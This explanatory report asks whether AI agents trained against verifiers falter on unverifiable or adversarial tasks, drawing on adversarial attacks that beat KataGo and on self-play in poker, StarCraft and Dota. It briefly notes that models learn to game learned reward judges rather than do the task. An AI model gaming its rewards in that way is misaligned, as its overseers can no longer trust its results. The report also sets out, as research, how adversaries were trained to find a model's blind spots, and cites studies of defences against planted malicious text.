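# Adversarial and Unverifiable Tasks as a Limit on AI Agents

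## The proposed limit and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools. It opens files, runs programs, reads the results and tries again. By 2026 agents had become very good at software and mathematics, where a test, a program or a rule can establish quickly and reliably whether an answer is right. Anything that can do this is called a verifier. A lot of human work has no verifier. A diplomat, for example, has no test for whether the treaty she signed was the best one available, and she has to negotiate with a delegation that is trying to get more from her.

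The proposed limit is the claim that agents which excel at checkable tasks will falter where no verifier exists or where opponents adapt. It comes up in disputes about how soon AI will do the work of researchers and executives, and about whether an AI system could outmanoeuvre people who resist it. The argument has four steps:

1. The recent gains of AI agents came largely from training against verifiers.
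2. That training needs fast, reliable feedback and a world that does not fight back.
3. Much consequential activity, such as war, negotiation and company strategy, offers neither.
4. So an agent's skill at software need not carry over to such activity.

The argument is weaker than it sounds, because it shows only that skill at checkable tasks need not carry over to other tasks. Concluding that it will not carry over requires a further premise, that what a model learns from checkable tasks is of little use elsewhere. Most of the disagreement is about that unstated premise.

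### How training against a verifier works

The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name introduced in *Tulu 3* (2024). A model tries a task many times, and a verifier checks the attempts to determine which behaviour the training strengthens. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores answers with a reward model, a second AI model trained to predict what people prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a verification function. By 2026, the newer method had become the dominant way to train language models to reason at length before answering, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

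A coding task shows the mechanism. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMidas*, took existing open-source programs, removed a working part from each and trained a model to write the part again. Suppose the program merges log files and the merging code is what they removed. Training then goes like this:

1. The model receives the damaged program and a statement of what the missing part must do. The tests stay outside its workspace.
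2. It makes 32 separate attempts.
3. After each attempt the tests run on the finished program and return a pass or a fail, worth 1 or 0.
4. The training algorithm compares each attempt with the other 31.
5. It adjusts the model so that the behaviour in the better attempts becomes more likely and the behaviour in the worse ones less likely. Then the next task begins.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a Chinese reasoning model, gives the formula for the comparison in the fourth step. Each attempt gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages it. The advantage is the attempt's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 8 of the 32 attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each fail about −0.6. If all 32 fail, no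 attempt differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from the task.

All this depends on being able to restart the task. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a related method for software with a visual interface, every attempt begins in a fresh workspace. An attempt that fails any requirement scores zero, and a success credits the whole sequence of actions that produced it. Nobody has to identify which of the model's several hundred actions were useful, because with enough attempts, useful actions appear more often in the successful ones than in the failed ones.

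Building the verifier takes work. Ye and colleagues ran each task's tests twice on the damaged program, where they had to fail, and four times on the original, where they had to pass. They also used agents to search for leaked copies of the answer, and kept only tasks that a strong model sometimes passed and sometimes failed. That left 5,545 tasks. Training on them raised the model's pass rate from 10.0% to 21.7% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of software repair, and from 63.7% to 72.2% on a test of command-line work.

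### Where the procedure breaks down in a negotiation

Suppose a manufacturer now wants to train the same model to negotiate a three-year supply contract. The task is no harder to write down than before, but the model cannot make 32 attempts at one contract. There is only one supplier, the supplier remembers the first offer, and nobody can reset the talks to an earlier point.

Nobody scores the negotiation when the two sides sign. The manufacturer knows the price it paid but not the lowest price the supplier would have accepted. It may become clear in the third year whether the delivery clauses were wise, but by then a swing in the steel market may have outweighed anything the negotiator did. With one attempt and no reward, there is no group average, so the formula can't be applied.

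A supplier can also adapt to the model's behaviour, whereas the log-merging code stays the same however often the model practises on it. Suppose an early walk-out did win a better price and training strengthened the habit. A supplier who has seen one walk-out will expect another and raise the opening price to allow for it.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made the point about restarts in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), before the present boom in this kind of training. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, could go back to a position and try another move, which nobody can do in the real world. They added that if each step carries some risk of a dead end and the reward comes only at the end, the share of attempts that earn any reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. At a risk of 1% per step, about 37% of attempts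 get through 100 steps and about 0.004% get through 1,000.

Simulation can provide some of what the real negotiation lacks. If a second AI model plays the supplier, and the trainer gives it a secret lowest price, the trainer can restart the negotiation and judge the result. But the model learns to beat the simulated supplier, and only testing can show how much of that skill carries over to a real one, who has money at stake and can change tactics.

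### Checkability and opposition are separate

The negotiation has no clear verdict, and it also has an opponent who learns. Arguments for the limit often treat these as one problem, though either can occur without the other. Helen Toner's talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025) lists them as separate causes of AI's uneven ability. Some tasks are hard to verify, and some settings contain people who want the AI to fail. A scientific team using AI for its own research has nobody working against it, even if good research is hard to recognise, whereas a military user has an enemy with strong reasons to make the system fail.

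| | No opponent adapts | Opponents adapt |
|---|---|---|
| **Success is easy to check** | Rewriting deleted code; a formal proof; breaking into an undefended test network | Chess, Go, poker, StarCraft |
| **Success is hard to check** | A philosophy essay; open-ended research | A war; a business negotiation; a long covert campaign against a defended network |

Some tasks only partly fit these categories. An election forecast can be clearly checked, but only months later. A trader's profit is easy to measure, though much of it comes from luck, and price patterns weaken once people trade on them. The board game Diplomacy has a definite winner, but players often break their promises to each other during the game.

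*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, lists games with a win or a loss, along with mathematics and code, as domains where training with verifiable rewards applies. In chess, for example, an opponent who adapts is no obstacle to training, because the program can play itself millions of times and each improvement gives it a stronger opponent to learn from. The trained program may still be exploitable, meaning that an opponent who searches for its particular weakness could beat it. But the argument is too strong as stated when it requires an environment without adversaries, because training can cope with adversaries that are easy to simulate if the outcome can be verified.

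The AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) is the best-known account of what makes tasks easy or hard to check. Wei observes that many tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are far easier to check than to do, while others are harder to check. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. He concludes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and calls this verifier's law. He gives five conditions that make a task suitable for such training: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are.

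None of the conditions in Wei's list concerns opponents. Winning a game of chess easily meets them even though it involves an opponent, while fighting a war involves an enemy and also fails almost all of them. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), Eric Drexler points to the many weapons that performed unpredictably in actual conflict and to the cycle of measure and countermeasure that begins once fighting starts.

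Wei also observes that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics contest or a good set of test cases for a programming problem. Ye and colleagues did this on a large scale. Tasks can therefore move between rows of the table, and they move fastest where someone expects to profit from the change.

### The strong version and the weak version

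The strong version of the limit is that current training methods cannot overcome it, while the weak version is that progress on unverifiable and adversarial tasks is real but slower than on checkable ones. The best-known sceptics come close to the strong version, though partly for reasons that have little to do with training.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will change society at the pace of earlier technologies such as electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They attribute this to "irreducible error", meaning that chance plays such a large part in both tasks that skilled people are already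 near the best anyone can do. They give little weight to persuasion experiments in which subjects who give in lose at most a £20 bonus.

That is a claim about the task. If it is right, neither a training method nor a perfect verifier will help. The training problem could still be real even if the claim is wrong. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), lists the forecasting and persuasion predictions among those that have proved false or soon will.

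Elsewhere in the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor do argue from feedback. AlphaZero improved by playing, and self-driving cars improved by driving, which gave their makers better data for building better cars. This process took a few hours for AlphaZero and more than two decades for the cars, because a mistake on the road can kill someone. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Narayanan separates the harm errors cause from the difficulty of collecting data. Errors do less harm in a tool that writes research reports than in one that shops with the user's money. He and Kapoor leave military AI, the most adversarial case, out of their analysis.

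Barak and Edelman reach a similar conclusion by considering how far ahead a plan must look. They argue that long-range strategy involves many people who are hard to predict, so past some horizon even the most sophisticated planner does no better than simple rules of thumb. They expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive, and they doubt the value of "3-dimensional chess", meaning plans so deep that no human could follow them. They allow that long-term AI may be possible, but expect it to have only a small advantage over people helped by good short-term AI. As evidence they cite Swedish army test scores, in which chief executives of large firms averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2. This evidence is weak, because firms choose executives for many reasons besides test scores, and differences among humans are a poor guide to how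 a mind well outside the human range would perform.

Their argument about length has also held up only in part. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), estimated that with good supporting software, the public models of March 2026 could succeed half the time on programming jobs that would take a person between a month and several years, provided the jobs were easy to check and needed few new ideas. The agent writes its own tests, works against them and repairs what fails, so an early mistake seldom ruins the job. Length seems to be a serious obstacle mainly when the agent can't check its work along the way.

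Greenblatt, Toner and Wei all hold something like the weak version. Wei expects a "jagged edge", with AI much better at verifiable tasks. Toner thinks AI may keep improving but stay bad at important things for a long while, and may still surpass people at most or all tasks eventually. Greenblatt finds that AI judgement in unclear cases improves markedly more slowly than general skill as an agent. The weak version is compatible with expecting very fast change, and Greenblatt almost doubled his estimate of the chance that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%.

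### Does skill transfer?

The opposing view is that general skill carries over. Somebody who learns to plan, notice errors and try another approach can use those skills in any field, and the same might be true of a model. Ye and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They trained a model only on rewriting missing functions, yet it also improved at translating code and building whole programs. It explored unfamiliar code more and checked its work in more varied ways, even on tasks it wasn't trained on. But all of those tasks had a verifier, and checking one's work is less useful when there is nothing to check it against.

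The evidence is less encouraging outside the checkable fields. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a first version of the model trained only on mathematics, code and logic. Its score on a hard mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its performance in writing and on open-ended questions remained limited. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a more controlled experiment, held the training algorithm and the number of prompts fixed and varied the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. Training with a verifier improved reasoning, but the gains in open-ended conversation levelled off far below those from training with a reward model. Training on open-ended prompts with a reward model also brought large gains in reasoning and coding.

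This result supports the suspicion that skill learned on checkable tasks transfers poorly to other tasks. But it counts against the strong version of the claim, because a learned judge of quality was a usable substitute for a verifier, at least in conversation. Models are known to learn to score well with such judges instead of doing the task well, and DeepSeek's developers confined this kind of reward to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. *RLPR* (2025) accepts that the standard method works only with robust verifiers and tries another substitute, rewarding a model according to the probability it assigns to a known good answer.

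Overall progress in AI is consistent with the limit but doesn't prove it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of ability, with a trend roughly two to three times faster for reasoning models than for others. Epoch AI later reported that the leading models had gained 14 points a year on its general index since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to verify.

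The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although it is also an automatically scored programming test. Models get five attempts at unusual problems and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training had not concentrated on these conditions. If that explains the result, skill may fail to transfer even from one checkable task to another. However, the data are sparse, with only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

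A popular measure of progress is skewed in the same way. The research organisation METR tracks time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, notes that a program could score every task in METR's original set and that none involved dealing with other agents. The trend was therefore not evidence for or against a limit on adversarial or unverifiable tasks.

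Training may not explain the whole gap. A verifier helps developers train a model, and it also lets the model test its own work on the job. Greenblatt thinks the gap between tasks an agent can check itself and tasks only its trainers can check is much larger than the gap between tasks only trainers can check and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If so, better training signals would close only part of the overall gap. For example, an agent trained on ten thousand simulated negotiations still couldn't test an offer before making it in a real one.

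### What would count for and against the limit

The strong version predicts that agents will stay roughly where they are on unverifiable and adversarial tasks while their scores on checkable ones keep climbing. Steady improvement on the unverifiable and adversarial tasks under present methods would refute it, even from a low base. The weak version predicts that agents will improve more slowly on these tasks than on checkable ones. It would count strongly against this version if agents improved at negotiation or research judgement as fast as at code, particularly if nobody had trained them for it.

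In tasks with opponents, the most telling evidence is how an agent performs after people have faced it many times. A lead that shrinks as people study the agent supports the limit, while a lead that lasts against opponents with time, motive and knowledge of its habits counts against it. A single average score against unprepared opponents cannot distinguish these cases. Attacks on computer networks allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can run the same attack without defenders and then with defenders on duty.

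An AI agent's failure is weak evidence for the limit on its own, because if skilled people do equally badly in the same conditions, the result may reflect irreducible error rather than a weakness of AI. Progress is also hard to measure on a task without a verifier, since somebody has to judge the results, and that judgement will be slow, expensive or open to dispute. No experiment fully removes this problem. Solid evidence is easiest to gather on tasks where success is clear and nobody resists, but the limit is not supposed to apply to those tasks.

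## A superhuman Go program beaten by a weak opponent

Go is a good first test of the adversarial half of the limit because every game has a clear winner and programs have long played it better than people. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one in 2016. Its open-source successors became stronger still, and they learned by playing many games against an opponent that was trying to win. That practice did not make them safe from hostile opponents. Researchers trained a program that beat the best of these successors almost every time, even though human amateurs could beat the new program.

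### Average performance and exploitability

A player can have high average performance against a given field of opponents and still be highly exploitable. Exploitability is how much the player loses to the opponent best suited to beat them.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference. Count a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. Suppose Anna plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, while her opponents play scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each. Her rock earns 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 a round on average, her paper loses 0.40, and her scissors break even. Overall she gains 0.5 × 0.40 − 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10 a round, so a league table would show her as a good player.

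Then she meets someone who always plays paper. She loses when she plays rock, which is half the time, wins the quarter of rounds when she plays scissors, and draws the rest, so she loses 0.25 a round on average. No opponent can do better against her, since always playing rock would break even and always playing scissors would lose. Always playing paper is the best response to Anna, meaning the strategy that does best against one particular fixed strategy.

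Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, give the general formula for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In slightly simpler notation it is:

exploitability of s = v(BR(s), s) − V

Here s is the player's strategy and BR(s) is the opponent's best response to it. v(BR(s), s) is what the opponent wins on average by playing that response, and V is what the opponent would win if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors V is zero, so Anna's exploitability is 0.25. A player who chooses each move a third of the time scores zero on average against any opponent, and so has an exploitability of zero. When both players do this they are in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

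Playing each move a third of the time is safe, but it wins nothing on average against the scissors-lovers, from whom Anna was winning 0.10 a round. Caen and colleagues measured this trade-off in a poker game with only six cards, which is small enough for a computer to find exact best responses. They trained a program to depart from equilibrium play whenever an opponent seemed to have a weakness. The program won 0.82 big blinds (the standard betting unit) more per hand than equilibrium play against a reckless raiser, but it did worse than equilibrium play against some opponents whose mistakes were small.

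The opponent who beats Anna always plays paper and is a terrible player by ordinary standards, losing 0.40 a round to the scissors-lovers. So Anna beats the scissors-lovers, the scissors-lovers beat the paper player, and the paper player beats Anna. Something very similar happened in Go.

### Training an opponent against KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself (self-play). Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then uses the network to explore how the game might continue. The amount of search is counted in visits. At 4,096 visits a move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

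Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, so nobody can calculate the best response to KataGo. But any opponent that beats it shows that its exploitability is at least so high, and Wang and colleagues set out to train one:

1. They froze KataGo, so that it learned nothing from the games.
2. They gave the adversary a network with random settings and had it play against the frozen program. It learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's would have taught it to imitate KataGo.
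3. When the adversary planned ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict the replies. It could query the network about any position but had no access to the network's internal weights.
4. It began against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers moved it on to a later version or allowed KataGo more search.

The first adversary trained this way tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It worked only when KataGo used little or no search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from making such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test. When they repeated the training against the patched program, they got a quite different and much more effective attack.

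Training this second adversary took just under 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo playing at 4,096 visits a move. Whether KataGo had the rule against early passes made little difference. More search helped KataGo only up to a point. At ten million visits a move, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games to an adversary using 600 visits.

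The same adversary loses to human amateurs, which is how Wang and colleagues knew they had found a specific weakness in KataGo rather than built a better Go player.

Other superhuman programs shared KataGo's weakness. With no further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but a player that weak should lose every game against programs this strong.

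People transferred the attack to other bots better than the adversary program did. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time without computer help. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the method against several more top programs.

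### The blind spot

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties. The attacker starts by making a small, safe group inside KataGo's territory. KataGo surrounds it with a large ring of stones, and the attacker loosely surrounds the ring. Then the attacker fills the ring's liberties. KataGo has plenty of time to save the ring but plays elsewhere, and it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until a move or two before the capture.

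David Wu, who created KataGo, gave the most likely explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online essay about the attack. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. Such a network would naturally count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone, with each stone adding the liberties beside it. This works for a group shaped like a chain or a tree, but in a ring the total can travel all the way round and include the same liberties two or three times, so that a group close to capture looks safe.

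A more careful method of counting would be harder to learn, and self-play produced almost no positions that required it. Wu estimates that large rings of the dangerous kind arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. He also had some direct evidence that the ring was responsible, since the misjudgement went away when he edited a position to break it, even if the group inside remained surrounded. He was more than 70% confident that the combination of network type and scarce data was the main cause.

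If he is right about the data, that would explain how a program can practise against itself for years and still be exploitable. Its opponent has the same habits, so their games rarely reach the positions where those habits fail.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, which is a stronger test than only replaying the old attack.

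KataGo's developers had already begun the first defence in December 2022, when they started a small share of its self-play games from hand-built positions with the ring attack under way. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and a new adversary then trained against KataGo. For the third, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players when given enough search.

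| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 network | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 network | Ring attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
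| Nine-round arms race | The same newly trained attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine-round arms race | Last adversary of the race, trained for longer | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence failed against some new attack. In the "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. Training that attack took 6% of the computing power used to train its victim, and the newly trained attack on the arms-race program took less than 5%.

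The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The retrained ring attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 network, but only 27% when KataGo had 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI. In the arms race, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had just trained on, given enough search. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

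So a known attack is easy to defend against, but learning to resist one ring attack does little to protect KataGo from the next. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu points out that ring fights come in an enormous number of varieties, depending on the size of the ring, the liberties on each side, the state of the group inside and much else. Once an adversary finds one or two varieties that work, it has no incentive to look for others, so KataGo learns only about those. A human amateur who has understood the trick sees all the varieties as the same thing.

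The vision transformer's failure also means that Wu's explanation needs correcting. Convolutional networks can't be the whole cause if a program without one has the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the more likely cause, which fits Wu's point about scarce data.

More recent work hasn't settled whether a robust Go program is possible. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, presented in 2025 by Ju, Wu and colleagues, reports that mixing the two types of network cut the chance of a successful ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, they measured this on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, and the programs that Tseng and colleagues defended also did well against old attacks. A convincing test would need an adversary trained against the mixed network.

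In 2026 KataGo itself adopted a transformer design. *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis company AI Sensei, reports that the new design plays significantly better and misreads complicated fights less often. That is an improvement in average performance, and the earlier vision transformer is a good reason not to assume that KataGo also became less exploitable.

### Does the result carry over to AI agents?

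KataGo was far better than any human, its opponents could only place a stone or pass, and it trained entirely through contests. An AI agent that negotiates contracts has none of these advantages. If skill didn't make KataGo safe from a determined opponent, it is even less likely to protect the negotiating agent. Tseng and colleagues draw roughly this conclusion about open-ended applications.

One weakness of the comparison with Go is that attackers elsewhere may have less access to their target. Wang and colleagues could rehearse against a frozen copy of KataGo for as long as they liked, whereas a supplier can't rehearse a negotiation thousands of times against the buyer. But the supplier may be able to rent or download the model the buyer uses, and only one person needs this access. Pelrine learned the ring attack from games against one copy of KataGo and used it on bots he had never trained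 against, so a weakness found in one copy of an agent might well work against the others.

Readers of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* raised the related objection that it was misleading to say humans beat the program, because they had only carried out a strategy that a computer had found using a lot of computation. The author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and that the score is what counts. I think both points are right and matter for the limit on AI agents.

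As far as Wang and colleagues know, the players who had used KataGo since 2019 had never exploited the weakness. It took an AI system that learned by playing games a program could score to find it, which suggests that such training can be useful even where opponents resist. People could then exploit the weakness without a computer's help.

A more serious objection is that KataGo never learned between games. A person who lost a ring of stones this way would watch for it next time, and a company can patch a deployed agent. The record of patches to KataGo is discouraging, since from December 2022 to May 2024 each one stopped the previous attack but left room for another. But those patches were slow, and Tseng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, defences that update the program while the attacker is still learning. A language model can also read instructions, which KataGo cannot, and a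 few sentences are enough to teach a novice how to avoid the ring attack.

Evidence from language models is mixed. *AutoDojo* (2026), a test of defences against malicious text planted in an agent's working material, found that limiting what the agent could do worked better than trying to detect the text, because an attacker can adapt to the detector. *GPT-Red* (2026) found that training attackers and defenders together made models more robust to attacks they had not been trained on.

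Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but results from other games make this less likely. *VGC-Bench* (2025) trained agents for competitive Pokémon battles, and the best one won matches against a player who had qualified for the world championships. Yet opponents trained specifically to beat the strongest agents won about 100% of the time, and strong human players learned to beat the best agent after enough consecutive games. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained opponent eventually beat the programs produced by every method tested, including one that trains programs against a league of rivals. Neither set of programs was as dominant as KataGo, so their weaknesses are less surprising.

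These results support a narrower claim than the proposed limit, which is that high average performance doesn't guarantee low exploitability, even after very long practice against an opponent. KataGo still beat nearly all ordinary opponents, so the results don't imply that a skilled agent will lose to them. The strong version of the limit would require the defences to make no progress, but they reduced some attacks to a few wins in a hundred and made others require more computation.

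### Reliability on easy questions

Language models show a similar gap between average and worst-case performance when nobody is attacking them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When a model had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the average for those five fell to 86%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes the best result on this stricter measure, 92.4%, to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

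Random errors alone would cause some of the fall. A model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The choice of questions matters too, because Kelly and colleagues built each group from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. The exam therefore focuses on weak spots, but it doesn't adapt to the model being tested, and its scores don't measure exploitability.

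An opponent might look for weaknesses in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text, just as extra search only partly protected KataGo. A model that fails on 3% of questions will be wrong about 3% of the time for an ordinary user, but an opponent who knows which questions those are and can choose what to ask can make it fail far more often.

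## Self-play in StarCraft and poker, and what language models gain from it

KataGo played an enormous number of games against itself and still had weaknesses that an opponent could find. Game theorists have known since the 1950s that simple self-play can fail, and for some games they know how to correct it. Poker programs that use the correction have beaten leading professionals who spent weeks looking for weaknesses in the programs' play. But the mathematics behind those programs covers only a narrow class of games, which doesn't include negotiation or war.

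### Why simple self-play can go round in circles

Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by training each new version to beat the one before it. If the first version plays rock, the second learns paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. The program has made no overall progress, even though every version beats its predecessor. StarCraft II, a video game in which each player gathers resources and builds an army to destroy the other, has a similar loop. An early attack tends to beat a player who spends everything on growth. A solid defence beats the early attack, but a player who spent the same money on growth will later overwhelm the defender.

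In 1951 the mathematician George Brown proposed a solution called fictitious play, in which the program trains against the average of all its past play. In rock-paper-scissors, it counts its past moves and plays the best reply to that mixture. If it starts with rock, and switches whenever a new move would do equally well, it then plays paper twice, scissors three times and rock three times. After those nine moves it has played rock four times, paper twice and scissors three times, and someone who knew these proportions could win an average of 0.11 points a round. After 900 moves the counts are 301 rocks, 299 papers and 300 scissors, and that person could win only about 0.001 points a round.

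The program never stops cycling, and even at the end it changes its move every three rounds. The latest version is as easy to beat as the first. Only the average over its whole history settles down, so the safe player to deploy is one that picks at random from that history. Julia Robinson proved, also in 1951, that these averages approach a Nash equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game, where one side wins whatever the other loses.

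Poker needs a method that copes with hidden cards, and the standard one is counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, which dates from 2007. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, describe how it works. CFR treats as one decision all the situations that a player can't tell apart, such as holding two kings after a certain sequence of bets, whatever the opponent holds. It then repeats these steps:

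1. Both players follow their current strategies.
2. For each decision, the algorithm calculates how much better each action would have done than the current strategy. This difference is the action's regret. The algorithm gives it more weight if the cards and the opponent's play often lead to that decision.
3. It adds the regret to a running total for that action.
4. In the next round, the player chooses among the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals. If the totals are −3 for folding, 2 for calling and 6 for raising, the player never folds, calls 25% of the time and raises 75% of the time.

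At the end CFR returns the average strategy over all rounds, for the same reason as fictitious play.

The average strategy is safe because low regret limits how much an opponent can exploit it. Suppose the first player won u per round on average during training, and each player's regret is at most ε per round. No fixed strategy could have won the first player more than u + ε against the second player's average strategy. Because the game is zero-sum, the second player won −u, and no fixed strategy could have held the first player's average strategy below u − ε. The value of the game lies between these two bounds, which are 2ε apart, so neither average strategy can be exploited by more than 2ε. As training continues, ε shrinks towards zero.

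### Where the guarantee ends

The argument fails with a third player, because the first player's winnings no longer determine what each of the others wins, so the two bounds can't be combined. A Nash equilibrium also offers less protection in such games. It guards only against one opponent changing strategy at a time, so two opponents who change together can hurt a third player who plays it perfectly. If each player has calculated a different equilibrium, their combined play may not be an equilibrium.

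Self-play has another problem when players share interests. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. One program trained by self-play might learn to keep left and another to keep right, so each does perfectly with a copy of itself, but the two crash when they meet.

Free-form language is harder still, because CFR needs a list of possible actions and nobody can list every sentence a negotiator might say. The effect of a sentence also depends on how the listener understands it, so a program that practises with a copy of itself can drift into a code that people don't share. The supply contract from the beginning of this report involves both language and shared interests, since both firms prefer a deal to no deal. Self-play may still produce a good negotiator, but no theorem guarantees it.

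### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II has two players and a clear winner, but far too many situations for CFR to list. A family of methods called policy-space response oracles works on whole strategies instead. Li and colleagues explain that the method keeps a population of strategies for each player and records how those strategies do against each other. It then finds a good mixture of them, trains a new strategy to beat that mixture, adds it to the population and repeats the process.

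DeepMind used a looser version of this idea for AlphaStar, which it described in *Nature* in 2019. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games, which already made it better than 84% of ranked players. It then trained for 44 days in a league with three kinds of member:

- **Main agents** were the ones DeepMind wanted to make strong. They played 35% of their games against themselves and most of the rest against past members of the league, especially those that still beat them.
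- **Main exploiters** played only against the main agents and looked for their weaknesses. They didn't have to be good at StarCraft in general.
- **League exploiters** played against the whole league and looked for strategies that none of its members could handle.

When an exploiter found a weakness, a frozen copy of that exploiter joined the league, and the main agents had to keep playing the copy until they could beat it. Main exploiters then restarted from the model trained to imitate human play, so that they would look for new weaknesses. By the end, the league contained almost 900 players.

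The exploiters were meant to prevent the kind of failure that KataGo later had, because an exploiter can spend all its training on one odd trick that ordinary self-play would miss. An early AlphaStar showed the need for them in January 2019, when the professional player Grzegorz Komincz, who had lost 5–0 to AlphaStar, won a live game against a newer version. He repeatedly flew a few units into its base, and each time AlphaStar pulled its whole army back to deal with them, so it never attacked.

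The final AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league on the public server, with all three of the game's factions, and ranked above 99.8% of active players. This is strong evidence that it played well on average. But AlphaStar played anonymously, so its opponents didn't know which games were against it and couldn't study it the way Pelrine studied KataGo. The ranking therefore doesn't show how well training against the exploiters removed its weaknesses. In later experiments in *Reinforcement Learning*, a trained opponent eventually beat even a league-trained program, which suggests that a league reduces exploitability without removing it.

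### OpenAI Five against the public

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. It trained by self-play, with about 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against older ones. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, in two straight games with a restricted choice of characters. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days.

Over those days it played 7,257 competitive games and won 99.4% of them. It lost 42 games to 29 different teams, so 13 of the losses were to a team that had already beaten it. One team reportedly won ten games in a row. If so, that team had most of the repeat wins and had probably found something that worked reliably.

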